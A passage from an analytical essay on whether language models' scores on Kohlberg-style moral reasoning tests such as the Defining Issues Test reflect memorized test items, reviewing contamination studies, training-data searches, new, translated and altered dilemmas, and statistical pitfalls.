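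| Target score matching (error in points) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73, from guessing on a five-point scale |

Han and colleagues conclude that popular questionnaires are strongly contaminated, and their results support this for some models and some measures. The average similarity of 0.31 is no better than the 0.32 they got by comparing each item with a general description of the trait it measures. A model could therefore do equally well using only the general meaning of a trait such as extraversion. GPT-5 scored clearly higher, at 0.56, and four other models reached at least 0.40, but most of the rest showed little sign of item recall on this measure.

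Of the four, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire is the closest to Kohlberg's tests, and models reconstructed it worst. The reported average was 0.17, against 0.30 for the general descriptions. GPT-5 scored only 0.31, although it restored 81% of the hidden words. One possible reason for this gap is that the reconstruction prompt identifies an item only by number, so a model that knows every item but not their order would write the wrong one and score low. Another is that some of the hidden words are easy to guess.

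Refusals distort the results in both directions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a similarity of 0.95 on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, by far the highest of any model, but that figure comes from only three answers because it refused 93 of the 96 requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused more than 98% of requests to write out items from the Big Five Inventory, yet it restored 73% of the hidden words, so it had evidently memorized more of the items than its refusals suggested.

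The hidden-word results are hard to interpret because nobody knows how an uncontaminated model would score. Han and colleagues use the weaker models as a rough guide and report the tenth-percentile score for each questionnaire. That score ranges from 0.16 on the Big Five Inventory to 0.41 on the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Either the weaker models have memorized much of the Portrait Values Questionnaire too, or its hidden words are easier to work out from context.

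The average of 0.94 for matching items to traits is probably the weakest evidence of contamination, although it looks like the strongest. The prompt shows the item and lists the traits, so a model can match them just by understanding English. A person who had never heard of the Big Five Inventory could still connect "reserved" with extraversion. To separate memory from comprehension, Han and colleagues would have needed new items that measured the same traits. If models matched those equally well, the 0.94 would not be evidence that they had seen the originals.

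Understanding an item can also help a model work out its points. If the model understands that reserved people are less extraverted, it can infer that the item is scored in reverse. A few models still did badly, including Llama 3.1 405B, whose average error of 2.29 points was worse than random guessing even though it scored 0.88 at matching items to traits. An error that large suggests a systematic mistake, perhaps in how the model read the instructions.

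Target score matching shows that a model can produce a score on request, but not that it does so without being asked. Similarly, the participants in Emler's experiment could answer like radicals but answered differently as themselves. A model that scores the options accurately can also still miss a target score. GPT-4o was off by 0.10 points when it scored the options, but by 0.77 when it had to choose an option that would earn a given score.

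Han and colleagues did not test the DIT or the Moral Judgment Interview, or measure whether contamination changed any model's results. Their study makes it plausible that strong models know how Kohlberg's tests work, since descriptions of the six stages are at least as easy to find as the scoring rules for a personality questionnaire. It gives much less reason to assume that models know the DIT's items, most of which are under licence. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and larger models in a family tended to show more contamination, so newer models may recall more.

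### Searching the training data

When a developer publishes a model's training data, researchers can search it directly for the text. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that does this for the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2. The tool highlights phrases in a model's answer that also occur in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. For one OLMo model, it searches 3.2 billion documents. A researcher could ask the model about the Heinz dilemma and check whether the reasons it gives appear word for word in a training document about Kohlberg. Short matches would be weak evidence of recall, because phrases such as "the value of human life" are common.

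Researchers can also start from the story and search for its text in training corpora. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) describes such a search for texts that psychologists use in reading experiments. For each passage, the search found the longest run of words that also occurred in two open training corpora and counted how often it occurred. The same method would work for the Heinz story and for Kohlberg's published sample answers. No such count appears to have been published, although the tools are public. Nik Khah used a free index that counts exact matches in milliseconds, and *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a method for exact search across internet-scale text.

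Three precautions for such a count follow from Nik Khah's work. First, the search should use single sentences, because copies often differ in punctuation or line breaks, and a single difference prevents a match. A 140-word paragraph typically returns zero even when the corpus contains the whole book. Second, the count should be treated as a minimum for the same reason, especially for the Heinz story, which textbooks print in several slightly different wordings. Third, each round of searches should include a sentence that the corpus certainly contains, because a result of zero may only mean that the index is offline.

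Finding copies of a text in the training data shows that a model was exposed to it, but the model may retain little of it. Nik Khah tested whether a model predicts sentences in its training data better than similar sentences that are absent. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a flawless test scores 1.0, this test scored 0.60 for ordinary sentences from novels, with no improvement between 1 and 1,000 copies. It scored 0.83 for famous lines, which had a median of about 1,200 copies. But lines that common in one of the two corpora were also common in the other, so Nik Khah could not separate the effect of exposure from whatever else makes a line famous. The famous set also had only 12 lines. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and a much bigger one might retain more from fewer copies.

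If the Heinz story had several thousand copies, it would probably belong in the same category as the famous lines. The DIT's licensed items are probably much rarer. A low count for them would be evidence about whether a model recalls the items, but not about whether it knows how they are scored.

None of this is possible for closed models, whose developers keep the training data private. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, reviewed 30 models and found that most had no public figures on how much their training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate them. Outsiders can search open corpora instead, reasonably assuming that developers who collect text from the same web find many of the same pages. Finding the Heinz story there would make it likely that a closed model was trained on it, but wouldn't show how often the story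 appeared in the model's training data or what the developer had filtered out.

### A recall test for one DIT dilemma

Researchers could combine these probes to test whether a model recalls the Heinz dilemma and its 12 considerations as they appear in the DIT. They would need a licensed copy of the test and a newly written control. The best control is a matched dilemma, a story with the same conflict of values but different characters, setting and wording. It should have 12 considerations of its own, with the same mix of stages and the same number of meaningless items.

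Tanmay and colleagues show one way to write the considerations. For each of their four new dilemmas, one author wrote the story and its considerations, and then all the authors independently assigned each consideration to a stage. They discussed disagreements and rewrote any consideration they could not agree on. The dilemmas were new in 2023 but can no longer serve as controls, because the paper includes all four. *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (2024) reprints one of them, about a software engineer named Timmy who must choose between fixing an urgent bug and attending his best friend's wedding.

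The control should also match the DIT's 1970s style. When Nik Khah compared the famous lines with ordinary modern sentences instead of lightly edited versions of those lines, the detection score rose from 0.83 to 0.94. A control in modern prose could therefore make a model seem to remember the DIT better than it does.

The test would have six steps, each in a fresh conversation. Two of the steps don't show the model any of the 12 considerations, so these come first.

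1. Give the opening third of each story and ask for the rest, once with the DIT named as the source and once without. Count the specific details that the model gets right.
2. Name the DIT and the story, and ask for the 12 considerations, first by number and then in any order. Asking for them in any order gives credit to a model that knows the items but not their positions. For the control, the model can only invent considerations, so their similarity to the real ones shows how well guessing works.
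3. Hide one informative word in each consideration and ask the model to restore it.
4. Show the considerations without a title and ask where they come from. A model that attributes the new ones to the DIT as well is recognising the format.
5. Ask which stage each consideration represents, and allow "meaningless" as an answer.
6. Give a ranking of four considerations and ask for its P-score, without supplying the formula. Then ask the model to rank the considerations so as to get the lowest, a middling and the highest possible P-score.

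The result that matters at each step is the difference between the two dilemmas. Suppose a model restores 8 of the 12 hidden words for Heinz and 3 of the 12 for the control. The Heinz words may just be easier, so people who know neither text should try both sets. If they restore 4 and 3, then one word of the model's five-word advantage is probably due to difficulty, and the other four suggest recall:

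recall advantage = (8 − 3) − (4 − 3) = 4 words out of 12

Twelve words per story are too few for much confidence. If the two sets were equally easy and the model had memorized neither, a gap of at least 8 to 3 in favour of Heinz would still occur about 5% of the time. All six DIT stories and six controls would provide 72 words in each set, and the same success rates would then be very unlikely to occur by chance.

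The stage labels in step 5 need to be interpreted differently. A model that labels both sets almost perfectly has scoring knowledge, even though the difference between the sets is close to zero. A model that does well only on the DIT's items has probably memorized the key. The meaningless items that sound lofty are especially useful here, because a model that correctly rejects the DIT's but assigns the new ones to stage 6 is unlikely to have understood either.

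A similar test would work for the Moral Judgment Interview. The researcher would name an issue and a stage, such as life at stage 3, and ask the model for the manual's specimen arguments about Heinz. The researcher would then compare the replies with the manual and with arguments the model writes for the control story. A general resemblance to the manual would be weak evidence of recall, since a competent speaker can invent a typical stage 3 argument. Replies that reproduce the manual's unusual phrasings would be better evidence.

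Even a large recall advantage would not show that the model used what it remembered when it answered the dilemma. Researchers could investigate this by testing many models and comparing each one's recall advantage with how much higher it scores on published dilemmas than on new ones. If recall inflates the scores, models with a larger recall advantage should show a larger gap.

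## Stage scores on published and newly written dilemmas

If recall raises a model's stage score, the model should score higher on published dilemmas than on new ones of the same difficulty. Few studies allow that comparison, because most researchers give models only published dilemmas. Tanmay and colleagues (2023) appear to have been the first to use both kinds.

### Five published dilemmas and four new ones

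The researchers tested seven models, all now several generations old: OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of ChatGPT, Google's PaLM-2, and Meta's Llama2-Chat. The published dilemmas were five of the six stories in DIT-1. Most of the models would not answer the sixth, about a doctor who might give a fatal dose of painkiller, so the researchers left it out. The four researchers each wrote one new dilemma in the same format, to include a wider range of cultures and to rule out contamination.

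One of the new dilemmas is about Rajesh, who has a job at a school in a small town in northern India. He eats meat, but the families near the school are vegetarian for religious reasons and will rent to him only if he promises not to cook or eat meat there. One landlord would let him eat meat indoors as long as he never tells anyone. The model has to say whether Rajesh should accept and rank 12 considerations, including whether a local law forbids eating meat, whether he would otherwise have to live far from the school, and whether society has a right to dictate what a person eats.

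The other new stories are about Timmy, the engineer with an urgent bug to fix on the day of his best friend's wedding; Monica, who did most of the work on a research project and whose friend wants to be first author of the paper; and Auroria, a country that could share its clean-energy technology with a poor and historically hostile neighbour.

A model may favour an item because of its place in the list, so Tanmay and colleagues used eight orders of the 12 considerations and all six orders of the three possible verdicts, making 48 prompts per dilemma. GPT-3 often picked the considerations in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, whatever their content. With a single fixed order, its score would have depended on which considerations were in those positions.

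The scores also need reference points, because some dilemmas have more postconventional items than others. If a model ranks the 12 items at random and k of them are postconventional, each of the four places has a k/12 chance of holding one. The expected P-score is then

10 × (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) × k/12 = 100k/12

Three of the published dilemmas have three postconventional items, so random ranking averages 25 and the maximum score is 90. The other six dilemmas have four, so random ranking averages 33.33 and the maximum is 100. Over all nine dilemmas, random ranking averages 30.56 and the highest possible average is 96.67.

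GPT-4 averaged 55.68, which is within the range for graduate students. GPT-3 averaged 29.84, about what random ranking would give. The other five models fell in between.

Tanmay and colleagues do not average scores on the published and new dilemmas separately, but their follow-up, *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, reports three models' scores on each dilemma. The table shows the English scores, with averages in the last two rows.

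| Dilemma | Random ranking | Maximum | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Llama2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz (published) | 25 | 90 | 64.0 | 45.7 | 46.5 |
| Newspaper (published) | 25 | 90 | 87.1 | 53.3 | 47.7 |
| Prisoner (published) | 25 | 90 | 30.7 | 20.8 | 17.2 |
| Student (published) | 33.3 | 100 | 56.5 | 55.8 | 52.8 |
| Webster (published) | 33.3 | 100 | 39.8 | 22.1 | 28.1 |
| Timmy (new) | 33.3 | 100 | 67.8 | 71.0 | 67.8 |
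| Monica (new) | 33.3 | 100 | 63.8 | 46.0 | 60.3 |
| Rajesh (new) | 33.3 | 100 | 41.2 | 61.5 | 68.6 |
| Auroria (new) | 33.3 | 100 | 50.3 | 56.5 | 51.3 |
| Average, published | 28.3 | 94 | 55.6 | 39.6 | 38.4 |
| Average, new | 33.3 | 100 | 55.8 | 58.7 | 62.0 |

Familiarity did not predict these scores. GPT-4 averaged almost the same on the published and new dilemmas, while ChatGPT and Llama2-Chat scored about 19 and 24 points higher on the new ones. Most models did well on Timmy, which none of them could have seen. Among the published dilemmas, all three models in the table scored higher on Newspaper, which is about a headteacher and a controversial student paper, than on the far more famous Heinz.

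The models scored lowest on two published dilemmas: Prisoner, about an escaped convict who has led an exemplary life, and Webster, about an employer in a prejudiced town. A model that ranked items at random on all 48 prompts would average within about six points of the baseline 95% of the time. GPT-4's scores on both dilemmas are barely inside that range, so they are hard to distinguish from chance. ChatGPT's score on Webster and Llama2-Chat's on Prisoner are clearly below it, which suggests that these models systematically chose lower-stage items.

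The follow-up's breakdown by stage supports this. On Prisoner, the models favoured considerations about upholding the law. On Webster, they all agreed that the employer should hire the minority applicant, but they ranked considerations of personal interest highest. A model that had memorized and used the DIT's scoring key could have scored 90 on Prisoner and 100 on Webster. These models were evidently not using anything they may have memorized about the DIT to maximise their scores.

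GPT-4 probably did poorly on Rajesh because something about that story or its considerations was hard for it in particular. Its score of 41 on this new story, compared with 64 on Heinz and 87 on Newspaper, is closer to what contamination would predict. But GPT-4 also scored 64 on Monica and 68 on Timmy, and the two weaker models in the table both scored above 60 on Rajesh.

### Why recall could still have raised the scores

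The main problem is that nobody knows whether the two sets are equally hard. The difference between a model's averages combines two effects:

published score − new score = gain from recall − extra ease of the new set

ChatGPT scored about 19 points lower on the published dilemmas than on the new ones. If the new dilemmas are no easier than the old ones, recall cannot have helped it. If they are 30 points easier, recall added 11 points. The scoring alone makes the new set about five points easier, because random ranking scores higher on it. Comparing people's scores on the two sets could show any further difference in difficulty, but Tanmay and colleagues did not give the new dilemmas to people.

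The comparison also uses only five published dilemmas and four new ones. The 48 prompts make the score for each dilemma fairly precise, but they don't make the dilemmas more representative. If the nine are treated as samples from two larger groups, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's difference between published and new dilemmas extends roughly 28 points in either direction. Its near-perfect tie is therefore compatible with a large gain from recall, or with none. The tie also depends on which dilemmas were included. Without Prisoner and Webster, GPT-4's published average would be 69, which is 13 points above its average on the new dilemmas. ChatGPT and Llama2-Chat would still score higher on the new ones.

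The choice of scale affects the result. On a scale from random ranking (0%) to the maximum score (100%), GPT-4 averages 42% on the published dilemmas and 34% on the new ones, so it does slightly better on the published set instead of tying. The other two models still do much better on the new set.

The four authors also assigned the stages. They took the reasonable precaution of labelling the items independently, but they had just designed the test and might share the same mistakes. One of Timmy's considerations is whether he should follow his conscience and his values of loyalty and friendship by attending the wedding. Conscience suggests stage 6, but loyalty to a friend suggests stage 3. If a model ranks such an item first, changing its label from postconventional to conventional lowers the score for that dilemma by 40 points and the average for the new set by 10.

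The wording of the new items may also make them easier. Rest took his items from people's interview answers, but several of Timmy's read more like summaries of Kohlberg's stages: whether he will get fired, whether he should please his friend, whether he would fail to uphold the rules of his profession, and whether he should "protect the rights and interests of the customers and the public". A model that had read a textbook summary of the stages could sort many of these by vocabulary. The new dilemmas rule out item recall, at least for models trained before their publication, but knowing how the test is scored may help a model more on them than on the originals.

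Adding new dilemmas also complicates the comparison with people, because the human reference values come from the DIT's own stories. ChatGPT averaged 48 on all nine dilemmas, slightly above the range of 40 to 46 for college students and average adults, but just under 40 on the five published ones. Llama2-Chat averaged 49 on all nine and 38 on the published five. The comparison of GPT-4 with graduate students still holds on the five published stories, although these are not the full test.

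Refusals cause a similar problem, because a model can gain three points by declining a dilemma on which other models do badly. PaLM-2 gave no answer to Prisoner, so its average of 52.24 covers eight dilemmas. When Tanmay and colleagues dropped Prisoner for every model, GPT-4's average rose from 55.68 to 58.81.

### The same dilemmas in other languages

The follow-up added no new dilemmas, but translation is another way to look for recall. English textbooks and websites discuss Heinz at length, and a model has probably read much less about him in Swahili. If recall of English text was raising the scores on published dilemmas, translation should lower those scores more than the scores on new ones.

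The researchers used Google Translate to translate all nine dilemmas into other languages. Native speakers checked most of the translations and suggested changing only a word or two per dilemma. The researchers then gave the test to GPT-4 and ChatGPT in Chinese, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Swahili, and to Llama2-Chat in all of these except Hindi. They translated the replies back into English to score them. Scores were generally lowest in Hindi and Swahili, which the researchers link to the smaller amount of training data in those languages.

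The scores in *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* allow a comparison between published and new dilemmas, though the paper does not make one. This table averages scores across the four translations used to test all three models.

| Model | Published, English | Published, translated | New, English | New, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 55.6 | 46.3 | 55.8 | 57.1 |
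| ChatGPT | 39.6 | 37.0 | 58.7 | 53.8 |
| Llama2-Chat | 38.4 | 28.9 | 62.0 | 46.4 |
| Random ranking | 28.3 | 28.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

GPT-4 shows the pattern that recall would produce. Translation lowered its average on the published dilemmas by about nine points and slightly raised its average on the new ones. The other two models' averages fell more on the new dilemmas than on the published ones. Llama2-Chat's average on the published dilemmas could not have fallen much further without dropping below chance, so its smaller fall there is weak evidence against recall. ChatGPT's average on the published dilemmas was not far above chance in English either.

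Heinz was the only dilemma in the set on which every model that took it scored lower in every translation than in English, across 14 comparisons. GPT-4 scored 64 in English, 60 in Spanish, 40 in Swahili, 38 in Russian, 34 in Chinese and 27 in Hindi, the last of which is close to the score expected from random ranking. The paper also reports that Heinz had the most statistically significant differences between languages, followed by Newspaper.

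This is the most suggestive evidence of recall in either study, because Heinz is the story most likely to have appeared in the models' English training data, but it comes from only one story. The Heinz considerations may translate badly, despite the checks, and a model might weigh a husband's duties differently in Hindi for cultural reasons. Russian, Chinese and Spanish textbooks discuss Kohlberg too, so a recall explanation would also have to account for why GPT-4 kept nearly all its score in Spanish but lost almost half in Chinese. Translating a newly written version of Heinz alongside the original would help separate these explanations.

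### Chatbots on existing versions of the test

Other researchers have given chatbots versions of the DIT without adding new stories. Their results show how high models can score on published material, but not whether recall contributed to those scores.

In *Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education*, Han (2023) gave ChatGPT the behavioral DIT, a shorter version of the test. It has eight questions on each of three dilemmas, Heinz, Newspaper and Prisoner. Each question offers three reasons, one of them postconventional. The score is the percentage of postconventional choices, so random guessing would average 33. ChatGPT made 11 such choices out of 24 and scored 45.83, which put it at the 40th percentile of 1,596 undergraduates, whose median was 50.

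General text from the web includes the Heinz story and explanations of how to score it, so a model can learn about Kohlberg's work without specialised training. This weakens one of Han's reasons for being impressed by ChatGPT's result, which was the assumption that its training text was general and not specific to moral philosophy or psychology.

Han's follow-up on the Prisoner story gives more evidence about why models score badly on it. ChatGPT first said that the neighbour should report the escaped convict, citing the need to uphold the law. Han then asked it to read Martin Luther King's *Letter from Birmingham Jail*, which psychologists in Rest's tradition treat as a model of postconventional reasoning, and to reconsider the dilemma. ChatGPT reversed its verdict and wrote about rehabilitation and the balance between justice and mercy. It could therefore give postconventional reasons about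 Prisoner, although it hadn't done so unprompted. However, this was a single conversation, and Han's request invited a postconventional answer, which the letter more or less supplied.

More recent studies have used DIT-2, which does not include Heinz. *Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots* (Han and Chua, 2026) reports results from August 2025, when four chatbots each took the full test ten times. The average P-scores were 57.6 for Claude 4.1, 59.4 for ChatGPT 4o, 63.0 for Claude 4 and 63.8 for ChatGPT 5. Each chatbot's scores varied little between runs, with standard deviations of one to three points, but they would also vary little if the chatbot recalled the same material every time.

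*Exploring Large Language Models' Responses to Moral Reasoning Dilemmas* reports DIT-2 scores for seven chatbots, from 18 for ChatGPT-3.5 to 72 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. ChatGPT-4o scored 44, about 15 points lower than in Han and Chua. Variation between runs is too small to explain this gap, so the prompts or the chatbot version probably differed. A researcher looking for a recall effect of ten points would have to hold both constant.

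The same study also used the Intermediate Concepts Measure for Educational Leaders, which tests moral reasoning in one profession. It is also an existing test, but probably much less widely discussed than DIT-2. The models ranked similarly on both tests, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the two Gemini models in the top three places and ChatGPT-3.5 last. If recall of DIT-2 were the main reason some models beat others, the order should have changed more on the less familiar test. However, the two tests have different scales, so the comparison cannot show whether recall raised all the DIT-2 scores.

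Not all later models score high. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 35 in English and 29 in Chinese on dilemmas from the DIT. The paper places these scores between self-preservation and social convention. Random ranking would score about 28 on the five published dilemmas and 31 on all nine, so the model's scores may not reflect any stage. DeepSeek-R1 is newer than GPT-4 and had more opportunity to train on commentary about Kohlberg, but it scored 20 points lower in English, so exposure to the material evidently does not guarantee a high score.

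### Free answers to six classical dilemmas

Kasat and colleagues let models write their own answers, as people do in Kohlberg's interview, whereas the tests above all had them choose from ready-made considerations. They tested 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and several smaller ones. The six dilemmas were Heinz, the trolley problem, an overcrowded lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell the truth, a theft of food and a broken promise. Each model answered each dilemma three times under each of three prompts: a plain question, a request to reason step by step, and a request to answer as a moral philosopher. A language model acting as judge assigned each reply to a stage.

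The judge placed 55% of the answers at stage 5 and 31% at stage 6, so 86% were postconventional. Another 10% were at stage 4 and 4% were lower. Kasat and colleagues compare this with a human distribution in which about half of answers are at stage 4 and a fifth are postconventional. They base that distribution partly on the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. That experiment did not measure Kohlberg's stages, so the human percentages are rough at best. The general contrast still holds, since Kohlberg's studies found that stage 5 was uncommon among adults.

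| Dilemma | Mean stage |
|---|---|
| Trolley problem | 5.61 |
| Heinz | 5.54 |
| Lifeboat | 5.47 |
| Broken promise | 5.40 |
| Doctor and the truth | 5.32 |
| Stolen food | 5.28 |

The two most famous dilemmas have the highest means, as expected if the models were recalling memorized arguments. Heinz and the stolen-food story are the most useful to compare because both involve a theft to meet an urgent need. Heinz scored 0.26 of a stage higher, but this is smaller than the 0.41 rise in the average when the prompt changed from a plain question to the philosopher's role, and the paper reports that even the differences between prompts were not statistically significant. The stolen-food story is also a classical dilemma, so a model may have memorized arguments about it too.

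The paper's own averages differ by a similar amount. Its percentages for each stage imply a mean of about 5.1, while its tables by dilemma and by model imply about 5.4. In one chart, only two models give any stage 4 answers, each about 11% of the time, which would make stage 4 less than 2% of all answers rather than 10%. Most answers were postconventional on either set of figures, but the figures are not precise enough to support conclusions about differences of a quarter of a stage.

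Recalling the standard answers to Heinz can also add little to the score of a model that already gets stage 5 or 6 on almost everything. There is even less room for improvement under Kohlberg's later scoring rules, which merge stage 6 into stage 5, because 86% of the answers would have the highest possible score. Most of the variation between 5.28 and 5.61 would then disappear, since it largely depends on how often the judge chose stage 6 over stage 5.

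Three explanations fit the high scores on the six classical dilemmas about equally well. The models may have recalled published arguments about each dilemma, learned to discuss any moral question in a principled tone, or reasoned competently about the cases. New dilemmas would help test for recall, but they would not distinguish a learned tone from competence.

Kasat and colleagues favour the explanation of a learned tone, which they call "moral ventriloquism" and attribute to alignment training, including training on people's preferences. Their one partial control is Qwen3-30B Coder, a programming model that they say received less moral training. It used a sparser moral vocabulary, as their explanation predicts. They also say that its mean stage was lower, but its mean in their table is 5.33, the same as DeepSeek R1's and higher than the 5.00 of the general-purpose Qwen3-32B. The control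 is therefore better evidence for a link between training and vocabulary than for a link between training and stage.

The paper also reports that some models gave high-stage reasons for lower-stage actions, which it calls moral decoupling. GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B showed it most. This would be good evidence that the models copy the tone of moral reasoning without doing the reasoning if the actions conflicted with the reasons. But in the paper's charts, breaking a rule counts as the action that fits postconventional reasoning, while Kohlberg's method allows high-stage reasons for either choice. For example, a model can tell Heinz not to steal because other patients may need the drug just as badly, without contradicting itself.

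### What the consistency statistic measures

The case for a learned tone depends largely on how consistent the models' responses are across dilemmas. Kasat and colleagues report an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) above 0.90 for every model and conclude that the models gave "logically indistinguishable" responses to very different dilemmas. The calculation, as their appendix describes it, cannot support that conclusion.

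Researchers often use an ICC to check whether several raters agree about the same subjects, such as judges scoring divers. Kasat and colleagues treated the models as the subjects and the dilemmas as the raters. In the version that their appendix names, the coefficient is roughly

ICC = variance between models ÷ (variance between models + leftover variance)

The leftover variance is what remains after accounting for overall score differences between models and between dilemmas. A high value of the consistency statistic means that the differences between models stay much the same from one dilemma to the next, though each model's score may still vary between dilemmas.

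Two invented examples show how far apart these can be. Each cell gives one model's stage on three dilemmas.

| Example | Model A | Model B | Model C | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's stage changes with the dilemma | 6, 4, 5 | 5, 3, 4 | 4, 2, 3 | 1 |
| Each model stays close to stage 5 | 5.1, 5.0, 4.9 | 4.9, 5.1, 5.0 | 5.0, 4.9, 5.1 | Below 0 |

In the first example, every model's score drops two stages between the first dilemma and the second, but the ICC is perfect because model A always scores one stage above model B, and B one stage above C. In the second example, the scores barely vary, but the ICC is negative because no model reliably scores higher than another.

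This calculation also produces one coefficient for the whole group of models, so it cannot yield the separate value that the paper reports for each model. A caption elsewhere in the paper names a different version of the ICC, which does penalise differences between dilemmas, and describes DeepSeek V3.1's value as notably low. That is hard to reconcile with a value above 0.90 for every model, and it is unclear which calculation the researchers ran.

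Other results are better evidence of consistency. The average stages for the six dilemmas differ by at most a third of a stage. Every answer from Qwen3-235B Thinking was at stage 6, and every answer from Qwen3-32B was at stage 5.

The models' recommendations varied more than their stage scores, however. They almost always recommended breaking the rule in the trolley, stolen-food and promise dilemmas, and almost always recommended following it in the doctor dilemma. They were divided over Heinz and the lifeboat. The Heinz and stolen-food stories are very similar, yet the models' recommendations differed, which suggests that the models were responding to some difference between the stories even though the stage scores were close.

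Even perfect consistency across dilemmas could be interpreted in two ways. Kasat and colleagues see it as a sign that the models are insensitive to the particular problem. Kohlberg expected people to reason at roughly the same stage from story to story, so he would have seen it as a sign that the stage was real.

The researchers are more careful about their conclusion than some of their wording suggests. They present it as a finding that models produce postconventional language, but only as a hypothesis that the models do so without the corresponding reasoning. They acknowledge that their experiments cannot prove alignment training caused the pattern. They also concede that their argument may be partly circular, since the highest stages describe much the same qualities that developers train models to show. The judge models had similar training and may score the same rhetoric highly, so the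 researchers recommend checking the judges' scores against human ones.

### Asking models about Kohlberg's stages

Researchers can also ask models directly about Kohlberg's stages. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Six Large Language Models* (Neuman, Coleman and Shah, 2025) studied how models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded to dilemmas such as Heinz and the trolley problem. A companion study, *Auditing the Ethical Logic of Generative AI Models* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025), gave seven models three sets of prompts. One set combined Heinz and other classic dilemmas with questions about the models' own ethical reasoning, including their use of Kohlberg's six stages. A model that has learned the scale has also learned which end is considered better, so its answers to such questions are mainly evidence that it has learned how the scale is scored.

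Another set combined five DIT stories with the four by Tanmay and colleagues, which no longer counted as unseen because they had been public since 2023. The last set had six new dilemmas, including one about dangerous surgery on a desperately ill child and one about protecting a refugee. The researchers wrote these because the older stories are so widely discussed that it is hard to tell how much of a model's answer comes from the literature.

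These materials could have supported a much better comparison than the one from 2023, with the same models answering classic, recently published and new dilemmas, but the study reports stage ratings only for the new set. GPT-4o rated how strongly each model emphasised each stage, from 0 to 100. Every model scored between 86 and 94 for universal principles (Kohlberg's stage 6) and between 79 and 88 for obedience and punishment (stage 1). Because the ratings are nearly as high for stage 1 as for stage 6, they cannot place a model at a stage, even on dilemmas it has never seen.

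## Rewording a known dilemma and changing its facts

New dilemmas may be easier or harder than published ones. Researchers can keep more of the story fixed by rewording or altering a famous dilemma instead. A reworded dilemma keeps every morally relevant fact, so the answer and the reasons should stay the same. An altered dilemma still looks like the famous one but differs in a fact that should change the answer or the reasons.

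### Two ways to edit the Heinz story

A reworded Heinz story might take place today in a Chilean fishing port. A mechanic's wife is dying of a blood disease, and a local pharmacist has developed the only drug that might save her. He charges ten times what it costs to make. The mechanic can raise only half the price, and the pharmacist will not lower it or wait for the rest, so the mechanic breaks in and takes the drug. The facts relevant to judging the theft are the same as in the original, so a model that answered that Heinz should steal because a life matters more than property should give the same answer for the mechanic.

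A reworded dilemma can still contain clues to the original. Lumenova AI (2025), a software vendor, published a version of the Heinz dilemma about an unnamed husband and a pharmacist that kept the $2,000 price and the husband's $1,000 shortfall. The model answered that the husband should steal the drug because human life typically outweighs property rights. A competent model could well give that answer, but so could one that recognised the numbers.

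The dilemma could be altered so that Heinz's wife understands she will die without the drug but has told him she wants no more treatment. The usual argument for the theft, that it protects her right to live, must then be weighed against her right to decide. Someone could still defend Heinz, perhaps because she might change her mind, but an answer that never mentions her refusal doesn't address the altered dilemma.

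In another altered version, Heinz has $5,000 in the bank and the druggist is willing to sell the drug for $2,000. Heinz can buy it, so he no longer has to break the law to try to save his wife. The price may still be unfair, but that hardly justifies burglary. This version is a cleaner test than the one with the wife's refusal, which leaves more room for reasonable disagreement.

A model could fail on either version without the failure showing in its stage score, because "life outranks property" might still earn a postconventional score even when Heinz can afford the drug. Researchers therefore also need to check whether the model's reasons fit the facts.

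The table shows what three explanations of a model's answers predict.

| Source of the answers | Reworded Heinz | Altered Heinz |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of the standard answers | The same answer if the model recognises the story, an unpredictable one if it doesn't | The standard answer, although the facts no longer support it |
| Competence | The same answer and reasons | A different answer, or reasons that deal with the changed fact |
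| Mere sensitivity to wording | Answers shift, although no relevant fact has changed | Answers shift about as much as after a harmless edit of the same size |

Reciting the standard answer to an altered dilemma is a more specific sign of recall than changing the verdict when the dilemma is reworded. Suppose, for illustration, that rewording changes the verdict in 30% of runs for a model that relies on recall and loses its cue, and in 25% for a model that is merely sensitive to wording. A changed verdict then favours recall by a factor of 0.30 ÷ 0.25 = 1.2. Suppose also that when Heinz can afford the drug, a reciting model still tells him to steal it in 80% of runs, and a competent model does so in 5%. One such answer then favours recitation over competence by a factor of 16.

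A model might ignore the changed fact for reasons other than recall, such as skimming every long prompt or treating the fact as a mistake by the user. Researchers can check for this by making the same change to a story that no model has memorized. If the model misses the fact there too, it is probably reading carelessly.

### The trolley problem by name and by description

The best-documented example of how much wording matters comes from the trolley problem and the footbridge dilemma. In both, one person's death would save five, but in the footbridge dilemma the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their overall consequences, would usually accept the one death in both cases.

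Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, put each dilemma 1,000 times to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, the second of which reasons before it answers. Their prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and asked for a yes or no and the number of people who would die. It did not describe the case, so the models had to recall it. GPT-4o answered yes in 41.5% of runs and o1-mini in 99.2%. On the footbridge dilemma, GPT-4o never answered yes and o1-mini did so in 40.1% of runs. Pfeffer and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT had become more utilitarian as it became more capable, though they acknowledged not varying the prompts.

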